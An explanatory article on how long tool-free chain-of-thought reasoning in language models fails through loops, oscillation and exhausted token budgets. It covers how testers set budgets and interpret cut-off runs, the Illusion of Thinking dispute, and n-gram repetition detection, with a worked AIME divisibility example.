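# How long chain-of-thought reasoning without tools fails: repetition, oscillation and exhausted token budgets

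## What long reasoning without tools is and how it stalls

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. On hard questions, it usually does better when it writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The full text of one chain is a trace. Many systems let the model use a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine. A model without tools has none of these and no outside memory, so it must do every calculation and keep every partial result in the text it writes. On contest mathematics, its traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Some never reach a conclusion because the model repeats itself, goes back and forth between wrong answers, or works through cases until it hits the length limit.

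### How a trace grows

For each new token the network reads the question and everything written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token and adds it to the end, and the network starts again on a text that is one token longer. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these single steps, where the bar means "given":

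P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model cannot delete anything it has written. If line 10 of a trace contains a wrong sum, that sum is part of the input for every later line. The model can write that the sum was wrong, but later tokens then depend on both the error and the correction.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. With u for a token's score and t for the temperature, token i has the probability

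p(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and about 148 times as likely at 0.2. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In theory, greedy decoding gives the same trace whenever it starts from the same text, but in practice it may not. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) restarted one model five times from the same half-finished trace under greedy decoding and got two different continuations.

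### Why the working has to be on the page

Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer architecture, which produces each token in a single pass up a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for the current token and earlier ones, but the results from the top of the stack return to the bottom only as the token the model has just written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as working memory and argues that any long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through it.

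Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of dependent operations a network can carry out between one readable token and the next. An operation can be as small as one addition. At the maximum text length, the count is at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Many of those operations add up long lists of numbers inside the network, so the number of steps a person would recognise as reasoning is presumably far smaller.

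Experiments had suggested the same thing for years. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained Transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" and found large gains on tasks from long addition to executing computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect in very large models without extra training by putting eight worked examples into the prompt. They also found that accuracy was about the same as with no working when the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer, or when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. The benefit therefore came from writing out the reasoning steps before the answer.

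Models write their mistakes into the chain too. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which one model reached a wrong answer, and 46% were almost correct, with only a minor mistake such as an arithmetic error or one missing step.

Writing a result down also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), notes that such written workspaces grow with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking DeepSeek's R1 model to choose a historical fact, solve ten contest problems, and then restate the fact. The model skipped the first step in 30% of the 50 runs. In the others it restated the fact correctly nearly 85% of the time, and some of the failures were gibberish. Similarly, a plan such as "deal with the last digit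 at the end" affects the later text only if the model returns to it thousands of tokens later.

### From repetitive text to reasoning models

Language models repeated themselves long before they reasoned at length. Reports of this problem date to 2018, and Holtzman and colleagues made it widely known. They had GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes using beam search. This method looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability. The output reached the name of a Mexican university and then repeated it over and over. Sampling tokens from the full probability distribution avoided the repetition but produced incoherent text. Chain-of-thought prompting followed in 2022, with chains of a few sentences. By then repetition was becoming less of a problem, which Pipis and colleagues attribute to larger models and better training data.

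A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, or trace, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent one, in 2024, but OpenAI kept its traces private. DeepSeek released R1 with readable traces in early 2025. The main training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many traces and training makes the ones that end in a correct answer more likely. In R1-Zero, DeepSeek's preliminary version, responses grew longer as training went on, and the model began to reconsider its earlier text, often after writing "wait" or "alternatively". Developers can also make a reasoning model by distillation, which means training a smaller student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher.

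Qwen's developers warned of "Recursive Reasoning Loops" as early as November 2024, in the model card for *QwQ-32B-Preview*, saying that they lead to long responses without a conclusive answer. DeepSeek recommends running R1 at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Pipis and colleagues measured the problem on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Under greedy decoding, the small student model OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated some passage at least 20 times in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. They suspect that students learn their teachers' reasoning imperfectly. Loops also occur beyond small open models. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) used 700 problems that tend to cause looping and found loops in most of the reasoning models it tested, including closed ones.

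Since a looping run might never stop by itself, testers set a token budget, the number of tokens a run may generate before the software cuts it off. Pipis and colleagues allowed 30,000, and Marjanović and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 in their mathematics experiments. Non-convergence means that a run reaches its budget without ending its reasoning and giving an answer.

### A worked problem

One AIME problem from 2025 is small enough to solve here in full, and Pipis and colleagues published a trace in which a model fails on it. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 5* has the text and several solutions. There are 8! = 40,320 eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 exactly once. How many of them are divisible by 22? (The contest then asks for the difference between that count and 2025.)

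A number is divisible by 22 if it is even and divisible by 11. It is divisible by 11 if the sum of the digits in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 minus the sum of the digits in positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 is a multiple of 11. All eight digits sum to 36, so if the odd positions sum to S, the even positions sum to 36 − S and the difference is 2S − 36, which is even. The difference also lies between −16 and 16, because any four of the digits sum to at least 10 and at most 26. The only even multiple of 11 in that range is 0, so both sums are 18.

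Eight sets of four digits have that sum, and they come in complementary pairs:

- 1, 2, 7, 8 and 3, 4, 5, 6
- 1, 3, 6, 8 and 2, 4, 5, 7
- 1, 4, 5, 8 and 2, 3, 6, 7
- 2, 3, 5, 8 and 1, 4, 6, 7

Choose one of the eight for the even positions; its partner fills the odd ones. The last digit, in position 8, must be even, and every set in the list happens to contain exactly two even digits. That gives 8 × 2 = 16 ways to fix the set and the last digit. The other three digits of the set can go into positions 2, 4 and 6 in 3! = 6 orders, and the odd positions can take their four digits in 4! = 24 orders:

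16 × 3! × 4! = 2,304

The contest answer is 2,304 − 2,025 = 279.

### What a stall looks like

The indented lines below are illustrations invented for this problem. No model wrote them. The simplest stall repeats one step:

> The odd positions sum to 18, so the even positions sum to 18. The even positions sum to 18, so the odd positions sum to 18. The odd positions sum to 18, so the even positions sum to 18.

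Every sentence is true, but the counting never starts. A trace contains a textual loop when the same string of tokens recurs many times, and a statement loop when sentences or arguments recur, often reworded at first and verbatim later. The real trace from OpenThinker3-1.5B contains both. The model correctly derived the sum of 18, then set the last digit aside and required the three remaining even positions to sum to 18 alone, which would make the last digit 0. It called this a contradiction, went back to the rule for 11, derived 18 again and reached the same contradiction, then repeated the cycle about five more times. It left this loop by making a new mistake and started to list triples of digits that sum to 17. It then repeated the line "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no" for the rest of the run.

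A trace can also keep moving and come back to the same wrong total:

> 8 sets × 4! × 4! = 4,608. But that includes numbers with an odd last digit, so I should recount. There are 8 sets, and each half has 24 orders: 8 × 576 = 4,608.

The objection is correct, and half of those 4,608 numbers do end in an odd digit. The recount just leaves the objection out.

With two wrong totals in play, the text can swing between them:

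> 4,608 includes odd endings, so it is too many. If I put the 8 in an even position, I get 4 × 2 × 3! × 4! = 1,152. But the 8 can also be in an odd position, so that is too few. I go back to 4,608. That includes odd endings, so it is too many.

This is oscillation, repeated switching between candidate answers, including ones already rejected. In the example above, both rejections are correct, and the right answer is half of one total and twice the other. Marjanović and colleagues print a real example, in which R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. It reached the correct answer, 720, then got 240 by a second method. It had not settled which was right by its thirteenth round of reconsideration, and by the twentieth it had also produced 480.

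The last kind of stall contains no repetition and no error. The model tests the even arrangements one by one, comparing the two sums:

> 12345678: 16 and 20, no. 12345768: 15 and 21, no. 12345786: 17 and 19, no. 12345876: 16 and 20, no.

There are 20,160 arrangements with an even last digit, so at 20 tokens apiece the list would need about 400,000 tokens.

### Long but productive

A model can be reasoning well even when its trace is long and goes over finished work again. Suppose it reaches 2,304 and then starts again with the last digit fixed at 2. The three other even positions must now sum to 16. Four triples do that (1, 7, 8; 3, 5, 8; 3, 6, 7; 4, 5, 7), which gives 4 × 3! × 4! = 576 numbers, and the four possible last digits together give 4 × 576 = 2,304. This second solution, also on the Art of Problem Solving page, makes the trace much longer, but it uses a different method and would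 probably have exposed a mistake in the first one.

Marjanović and colleagues make a similar distinction in R1's traces. They call it a "re-bloom" when the model breaks the problem down in a new way and works through to an answer, and "rumination" when it briefly returns to something it has already examined. A re-bloom can still be wrong, as the 480 was. In 400 traces from four kinds of task, the share of repeated text did not correlate with how long the model spent reconsidering, so the length of the reconsideration is a poor guide to whether it contains anything new. On many contest problems, the longest traces were less accurate than those of medium length. The researchers caution that this is not an argument against longer reasoning, since a long chain may solve a problem that a short one can't.

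The two differ in whether the latest stretch of text adds something new, such as a partial result, a closed case, or a candidate that the model rules out and does not bring back. The loops and the recount above add nothing new. The list of arrangements adds something on every line but still fails, because 20,156 arrangements remain after the first four are checked. For a trace like that, the reader also has to compare the pace with the amount of work left.

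## Setting the token budget and interpreting runs that use it up

A tester has to set the token budget before seeing any of the model's traces. If a run uses the whole budget, the tester can't tell why from its length alone. The model may have been a page short of the answer, or it may have spent the last 8,000 tokens repeating one line. In both cases, the results file shows a run of exactly the maximum length, usually marked wrong. A few settings affect how often this happens and how much a reader can infer from it.

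### What to fix before the test

A test can break the no-tools rule unnoticed if it asks for a program and the grader then runs it. The grader's computer does the long calculation, and the model only has to write down the method. This fairly tests whether the model knows the method, but not whether it can carry it out in text.

The token budget can cover the thinking phase alone or the thinking and the final answer together. Most open reasoning models write a special marker between the two phases, so software can limit the thinking separately. A tester who does this should also limit the length of the answer, because the model may continue reasoning in it.

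Users of commercial models often choose a named level of "reasoning effort" instead of a number of tokens. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, lists the setting for every model, but the settings don't share a scale. GPT-5.5 ran at "xhigh", Gemini 3.1 Pro at "high" and Claude Opus 4.7 at "max", while o3 Pro and several others ran at their default settings. Only the entries for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 include a number of tokens, 10,000 for each. Another tester could repeat these runs, but couldn't tell from a level such as "xhigh" how many tokens the model could use.

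The effort level matters a lot for some models and hardly at all for others. *TuringSpace* (2026) reran 125 interactive CAPTCHA tasks with four models at every effort level. More effort helped some of them, but Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 29.6% and 33.6% at every level. *AutoformBench* (2026) has models use tools to translate advanced mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean. When four models were run at lower effort, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol lost a substantial share of their verified solutions, Claude Opus 5 lost a few, and Claude Fable 5 hardly changed. A tester who has tried only one level therefore can't say whether a failure would disappear at the next.

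Temperature can greatly change a model's accuracy. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 on block-stacking puzzles with greedy decoding (temperature 0) and with sampling. On puzzles with four blocks, its accuracy had already collapsed under greedy decoding, but it solved 44.1% with sampling. Greedy decoding is still common because it makes runs easier to repeat. In *Mellum 2*, the technical report on a coding model from JetBrains, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) used temperature 0 for all but two of their benchmarks.

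A single run can't distinguish a problem on which the model always stalls from one on which it stalls half the time. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. If five of them succeed, a standard 95% interval is 24% to 76%. With 16 successes in 32 runs, it narrows to 34% to 66%.

The tester needs a rule for scoring runs that are cut off at the token limit. The tester can count them as wrong, exclude them from the average, score the last answer that appears in the trace, or make the model answer at the limit and score that. This choice can change the overall score by anywhere from a few points to forty.

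### A model that finishes or runs to the limit

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a student of R1 with 7 billion parameters. They took 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and ran each one once, with greedy decoding and a ceiling of 10,000 tokens. In 113 runs (56.5%) the model ended its reasoning, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of those answers were right. The other 87 runs (43.5%) hit the ceiling, and 11.5% of them were right. In whole runs that is 109 and 10 correct answers:

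(109 + 10) / 200 = 59.5%

Whether the 10 cut-off runs count as correct depends on the scoring rule. The grading program looked for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", and then for a final number, so a run that had stated the right answer could be marked correct even if it kept going until it was cut off. The same 200 traces score 54.5% if all cut-off runs count as wrong and 96.5% if they are excluded.

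Oladri and colleagues suspect that some of the correct answers in cut-off runs were memorised, since old AIME answers are widely available online. They tested the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. All 11 runs that finished were right, and all 19 that reached the token limit were wrong. In a comparable run on the older problems, 6.6% of the cut-off runs had been right. At that rate, 19 misses in a row would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so their absence of correct answers is weak evidence for memorisation. The difference in accuracy between finished and unfinished runs was still clear on the new problems.

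Harder problems stalled more often, but a problem's position in the contest, which roughly tracks difficulty, explained less than 19% of the variation in whether a run ended. On the last five problems of each contest, all 18 runs that ended were right and all 41 that didn't were wrong.

Doomed runs used 870,000 tokens, compared with roughly 463,000 for the runs that ended, so they account for about 65% of all tokens generated. The researchers estimated that aborting doomed runs could save about 43.5% of the computation, which is too low because it is the share of runs that were doomed, and those runs are also the longest.

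### Would more tokens have helped?

The researchers' data can't establish their conclusion that the unfinished runs represent "a qualitatively different failure mode that more compute cannot resolve".

The runs used greedy decoding, which goes against DeepSeek's advice on temperature. The researchers acknowledge this and leave a comparison at temperature 0.6 to future work. They also repeated the 200 problems with the same settings while recording the network's internal activity, to study whether stalls can be predicted early. In the repeat, 124 runs ended, compared with 113 the first time. They attribute the change to sampling variability, but the problems were the same and greedy decoding involves no random sampling. The more likely cause is that greedy decoding doesn't repeat exactly in practice. For at least 11 problems, the run ended in one set but not in the other, so whether a run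 ends is not a fixed property of the model and the problem.

The other reason is that the condition the paper calls "uncapped" still stopped at 10,000 tokens. Pipis and colleagues allowed 30,000 in their study of looping, and Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000. The ceiling also lowers the average length of successful runs, which was 4,100 tokens, because a run that would have ended correctly at 15,000 tokens counts as a failure. That average therefore can't show that 10,000 tokens was enough.

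Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, provide better evidence for the pessimistic reading from a different model, Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model from NVIDIA. On hard problems its responses fell into two groups. Those under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, and those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time. Accuracy also dropped sharply with length on AIME 2024, where they sampled 32 solutions per problem, so greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation. For this model, allowing 25,000 tokens instead of 10,000 added almost no correct answers. Harder problems tend to produce longer responses, though, so some of these long runs probably failed because the model couldn't have solved the problem at any length.

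Kojic and colleagues saw the same behaviour when comparing Mellum 2 with other small models. On a noticeable share of prompts, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never ended their thinking phase. Without a cap, they filled the available space with reasoning and scored close to zero. Qwen publishes no recommended limit for models of this size, so Kojic and colleagues gave every thinking model 32,000 tokens, which they call "generous but arbitrary". They suspect that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, since larger models in the same families end their reasoning more reliably. Their tests also used greedy decoding, which may have contributed.

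For small models like these, raising the cap far beyond 10,000 tokens would probably rescue few runs. The 43.5% figure is much less general because it comes from one model using greedy decoding at one cap. A tester who samples at the recommended temperature should expect a different number.

### Sweeping budgets by forcing the end of thinking

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in the 2025 paper *s1*, gets an answer from a model whose thinking has reached a length limit. The software makes the model write the marker that ends the thinking phase, and the model then has to answer from whatever it has worked out so far. Rerunning a whole benchmark at each possible limit and just cutting off the text would give mostly unfinished sentences. The original method could also extend the thinking by adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop.

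In the version that Oladri and colleagues built, a small program counts thinking tokens. When the count reaches the budget B, the program sets the score of every token except the end marker to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, those tokens get a probability of 0 and the end marker gets a probability of 1. For this model the prompt itself opens the thinking phase, so the counter has to start in thinking mode. A counter that starts only when the model writes the opening marker will never start, which can ruin the experiment. Newer versions of vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, have a built-in thinking limit.

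The researchers tested B at 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy barely changed on two easier benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (contest problems easier than the AIME). With 256 tokens, the model reached 95% of the score it got without a thinking limit, and the researchers conclude that 256 tokens of thinking are enough for routine mathematics. They found no sufficient budget for the AIME.

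The conclusion about routine mathematics is weakly supported. The 256-token budget covers only the thinking phase. The whole response could run to 10,000 tokens, so the model could still reason in its answer after the forced marker. If it did, the sweep moved the reasoning into the answer and hardly shortened it. For MATH-500, the 95% interval for the sufficient budget also runs from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the whole range tested.

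The scores also look odd. Without a thinking limit, the model got 62.5% on MATH-500, barely more than its 59.5% on the much harder AIME. AIME answers are always whole numbers, while many MATH-500 answers are fractions or expressions, so the grading program may have marked some correct ones wrong. This error would lower the score at every budget and could help produce a flat curve. A tester who tests several budgets should record the lengths of both the thinking and the answer, and read a sample of the responses marked wrong.

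### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about token budgets began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely beyond a certain level of complexity. They used puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
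- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models on puzzles with a budget of up to 64,000 tokens, and analysed 25 runs for each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and a solution with unnecessary moves still counted as correct. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but both scored close to zero on large ones.

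The number of thinking tokens rose with puzzle size at first, then fell as the models approached the point of collapse, although most runs were still well below their token limit. The fall was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini. In many failed runs, then, the model stopped reasoning early, with most of its budget left, and gave a wrong answer, so these were not cases of non-convergence. In other failed runs, Claude settled on a wrong solution early and spent the rest of its budget without recovering.

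Critics replied that some of the solutions were too long to write down. The length of a Tower of Hanoi solution is easy to derive. To free the largest of n disks, the solver moves the n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

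Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, counted about 10 tokens per move, and the table uses that figure. The last column gives the chance of a perfect solution if a solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to write the list once | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
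| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0% |

A model can write out the solution for 12 disks in 64,000 tokens, but not for 13. The model was also asked to list every move in both its thinking and its final answer. Doing so for 12 disks would take 81,900 tokens, so a model that followed this instruction could complete at most 11 disks within the budget.

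Lawsen also pointed out that the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing with six or more. In a separate test, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Most attempts succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few attempts for firm statistics.

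Lawsen credits Claude Opus with writing most of this reply, and a later version corrects an error in the token calculation. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen said the paper was intended as a joke, and it contained many mistakes. But it circulated widely as a serious rebuttal, and its main objections still deserve an answer.

The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues now restrict that puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models they tested mostly failed with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves to solve.

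The objection about length does not explain the collapse on Tower of Hanoi, which began at seven or eight disks, because eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that this is far below the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short, quoting an output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". But a shortened answer should be a correct list of moves with the end missing. Shojaee and colleagues instead found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 for eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 for ten. They have also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

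The programs show that models know the method, which few people disputed. In the program test, the grader's computer would make the 32,767 moves, so the models didn't have to carry them out themselves. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt and asked the models to follow it, their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. Both results are consistent with models knowing the procedure but making mistakes while carrying it out.

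### What later replications found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. No response came near the output limit, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks, over ten trials per size. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth without finishing.

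The River Crossing results were very different once the puzzles had solutions. Gemini solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few legal ways across. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a token budget based on it alone will be too small for some puzzles with short solutions.

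Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without a sudden change in the model. The last column of the table falls from 77% to 1.7% between eight and twelve disks, although the solver is equally reliable on every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It gave models an explicit rule for each Tower of Hanoi move and relabelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy fell with length as it would if small random errors accumulated.

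R1 collapsed at eight disks under greedy decoding and at nine with sampling, so randomness in choosing tokens did not cause the errors and may have helped a little.

Even after these corrections, the 2025 models couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps in text with an ample token budget. The token limit and the unsolvable puzzles explain failures only at the largest sizes. The fall in thinking tokens near the collapse still has no good explanation. Shojaee and colleagues attribute it to a basic limit on how these models scale their effort, while Lawsen attributes it to a sensible decision to keep the output short. Neither has an experiment that rules out the other explanation.

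### Newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They again found high accuracy on small puzzles and abrupt drops on larger ones, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. They argue that a model that genuinely reasoned algorithmically would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. The table above contradicts that argument, as does their own formula for the chance of success on Tower of Hanoi, which is p raised to the number of moves, where p is the chance of getting one step right.

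Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. They built random formulas out of many terms, each of which contributes a 0 or a 1 to the result. At every step they give the model all the correct earlier terms, so mistakes can't carry over from one step to the next. They also give it new data, from which it has to find the next term. To do so it must first cancel the effect of the earlier terms, which takes more work as the formula grows.

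Small models failed at shallower depths than frontier models, but both got much worse as the formulas grew. Each answer is only one term, so the failures can't come from solutions being too long to write down. When the models could write and run code, this drop in performance disappeared.

Koplow and colleagues measured a weakness in long, exact calculation by text alone, which most tests without tools also require. This weakness reveals little about how well current systems reason overall. The same researchers cite reported solutions of open problems, such as OpenAI's for the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to combine ideas in new ways.

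Models with tools also exhaust their budgets. *AutoformBench* reports that successful runs end early while failures commonly run to the budget, even though its models can search a library and check their proofs as they go. Stronger models may allocate their tokens better. In *TuringSpace*, they didn't think more overall than weaker models, but they concentrated their thinking on the hard tasks, while weaker models thought for almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones.

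### Telling too little room from no progress

Three follow-up tests can narrow down why a run hit its token cap. They use more tokens, so it makes sense to apply them only to the cut-off runs or a random sample of them.

One way to test whether the cap was too low is to raise it and continue each cut-off trace from where it stopped, if the software allows it. A fresh run may take a different path, so its success wouldn't show that the original trace would have succeeded. Extending the 87 unfinished runs of Oladri and colleagues from 10,000 to 40,000 tokens would take at most 2.6 million more tokens. The useful figures are the number of runs that end, and the number that end correctly, in each further block of 5,000 tokens. If runs keep ending correctly, the cap was too low. If correct endings stop, as they did for Nemotron-4B, raising the cap further won't solve the problem.

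A trace that works steadily through a very long list, like the one that tests digit arrangements one by one, needs separate treatment because it fails at both 10,000 and 40,000 tokens. The tester can estimate how many thousand more tokens it would need by dividing the number of remaining cases by the number the model finishes per thousand tokens. The result often shows that no practical budget would be enough.

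**Forcing an answer at the cap** shows whether the model had the solution but didn't stop. The evaluator ends the thinking phase and gives the model a few hundred tokens to answer, too few to start the problem again. Lee and colleagues describe two AIME 2025 problems on which Nemotron-4B reached the correct answer, moved away from it and ran out of tokens without giving a final answer. Forcing answers at several earlier points can show when a model left the correct answer. If the forced answer is right at 4,000 tokens and wrong at 10,000, the reasoning in between did harm. An answer forced at the start, before any thinking, is a useful check for memorization. If the model is right at that point, it probably remembers the problem, and a correct answer at the cap is not evidence about its reasoning.

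**Resample from a midpoint.** Cut the trace in half, draw perhaps 16 new continuations at the recommended temperature, and compare them with 16 fresh runs that start from the question and have the same total budget. The comparison has three informative outcomes:

- If many continuations succeed, the first half was sound and the original run went wrong later, perhaps by chance.
- If the continuations fail but the fresh runs succeed, something in the first half is holding the model back, such as an early error or a loop that has already begun.
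- If both fail, the problem is probably too hard for the model at this budget.

Puzzles allow a sharper version of this test, because the position of the pieces contains everything needed to continue. *LEAD* (2026) describes two ways to use this on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. In the first, the tester repeatedly gives the model the current position and asks for as many further moves as it can manage. In the second, the model is given only the current position and makes one move. If it succeeds when given only the position but fails when continuing its own trace, the accumulated text is the likely cause. However, the tester helps the model by tracking the position for it, which amounts to an external memory, so these results should be reported separately from runs without tools.

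### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a score from long reasoning without tools:

- the exact model version, and whether the grader ran any code that the model wrote
- the token budget, and whether it covers the thinking, the answer or both
- the provider's name for the effort setting, if there is one, with the average number of tokens that the model actually used
- the temperature and the number of runs per problem
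- how many runs ended and how many hit the cap, with the accuracy of each group
- the overall score with cut-off runs counted as wrong, and separately any score that takes answers from unfinished traces or forces them
- the median and maximum length of the correct runs, so that readers can see how close they came to the cap
- for the cut-off runs, how many the tester followed up, by which test, and with what result

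## Finding and counting repetition in a trace

Software can check thousands of traces for verbatim repetition in seconds, so it makes sense to run that check before anyone reads a cut-off run. Reworded repetition is harder to find, and a person or another model still has to read the trace to detect it.

### Counting n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A trace of L tokens contains L − n + 1 of them, because one starts at every token except the last n − 1. Pipis and colleagues mark a response as looping if any 30-gram appears in it at least 20 times. A tester can apply the rule like this:

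1. Split the trace into tokens with the model's own tokenizer.
2. Take tokens 1 to 30, then 2 to 31, and so on to the end, and keep a count for each distinct sequence.
3. Flag the trace if any count reaches 20.
4. For flagged traces, record where the repeated sequence first appears, how long the repeating unit is, and whether the model had already stated an answer.

The method is easier to follow with smaller numbers. Suppose the rule flags any 4-gram that appears at least three times, and each word or number is one token. Here is an invented trace of 15 tokens:

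> So the sum is 18. So the sum is 18. So the sum is 18.

It contains 15 − 4 + 1 = 12 4-grams, of which five are distinct:

| 4-gram | Starts at token | Count |
|---|---|---|
| so the sum is | 1, 6, 11 | 3 |
| the sum is 18 | 2, 7, 12 | 3 |
| sum is 18 so | 3, 8 | 2 |
| is 18 so the | 4, 9 | 2 |
| 18 so the sum | 5, 10 | 2 |

Two of them reach three, so the rule flags the trace.

The rule detects a loop only when a 30-gram appears for the 20th time. If the repeating unit is u tokens long, the 20th copy starts 19u tokens after the first and takes up 30 tokens, so the loop must last at least 19u + 30 tokens. A single repeated token triggers the rule after 49 tokens, and a repeated 200-token paragraph triggers it after 3,830. In a budget of 30,000 tokens, the rule can't detect a loop with a unit longer than 1,577 tokens, even if the loop starts at the first token. With 10,000 tokens, the limit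 is 524.

### What the rule misses and what it flags by mistake

The small rule finds nothing in this trace, where no 4-gram appears twice:

> Each half adds to 18. The two sums are therefore 18. Hence both totals must equal 18.

The real rule has the same weakness. In the trace on divisibility by 22 described earlier, OpenThinker3-1.5B reached the same contradiction about six times, in different words. Those cycles are too few and too varied to trigger the rule. It flags the trace only because the model later repeated one line of arithmetic for the rest of the run.

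A changing number can also hide a loop. If a model writes "case 41 fails, case 42 fails, case 43 fails", every stretch of 30 tokens contains new numbers, so no 30-gram repeats.

Some correct text does repeat verbatim. The small rule flags the first of these examples, and it flags the second if each digit is a separate token:

> Last digit 2: 4 sets, 576 numbers. Last digit 4: 4 sets, 576 numbers. Last digit 6: 4 sets, 576 numbers.

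> 1/7 = 0.142857142857142857

Each line of the table covers a different case, and the decimal is correct. If each digit is one token, 1/7 would trigger the real rule after 144 decimal places.

Pipis and colleagues tested how much the loop rate depends on the two numbers in the rule. The table shows the percentage of responses flagged at temperature 0 for OpenThinker3-1.5B, its teacher QwQ-32B, and two students of DeepSeek-R1.

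| Rule | OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-gram, 20 times | 30 | 4 | 76 | 37 |
| 40-gram, 20 times | 29 | 3 | 75 | 36 |
| 30-gram, 60 times | 27 | 3 | 72 | 22 |
| 10-gram, 40 times | 38 | 6 | 77 | 41 |
| 10-gram, 20 times | 59 | 16 | 80 | 47 |
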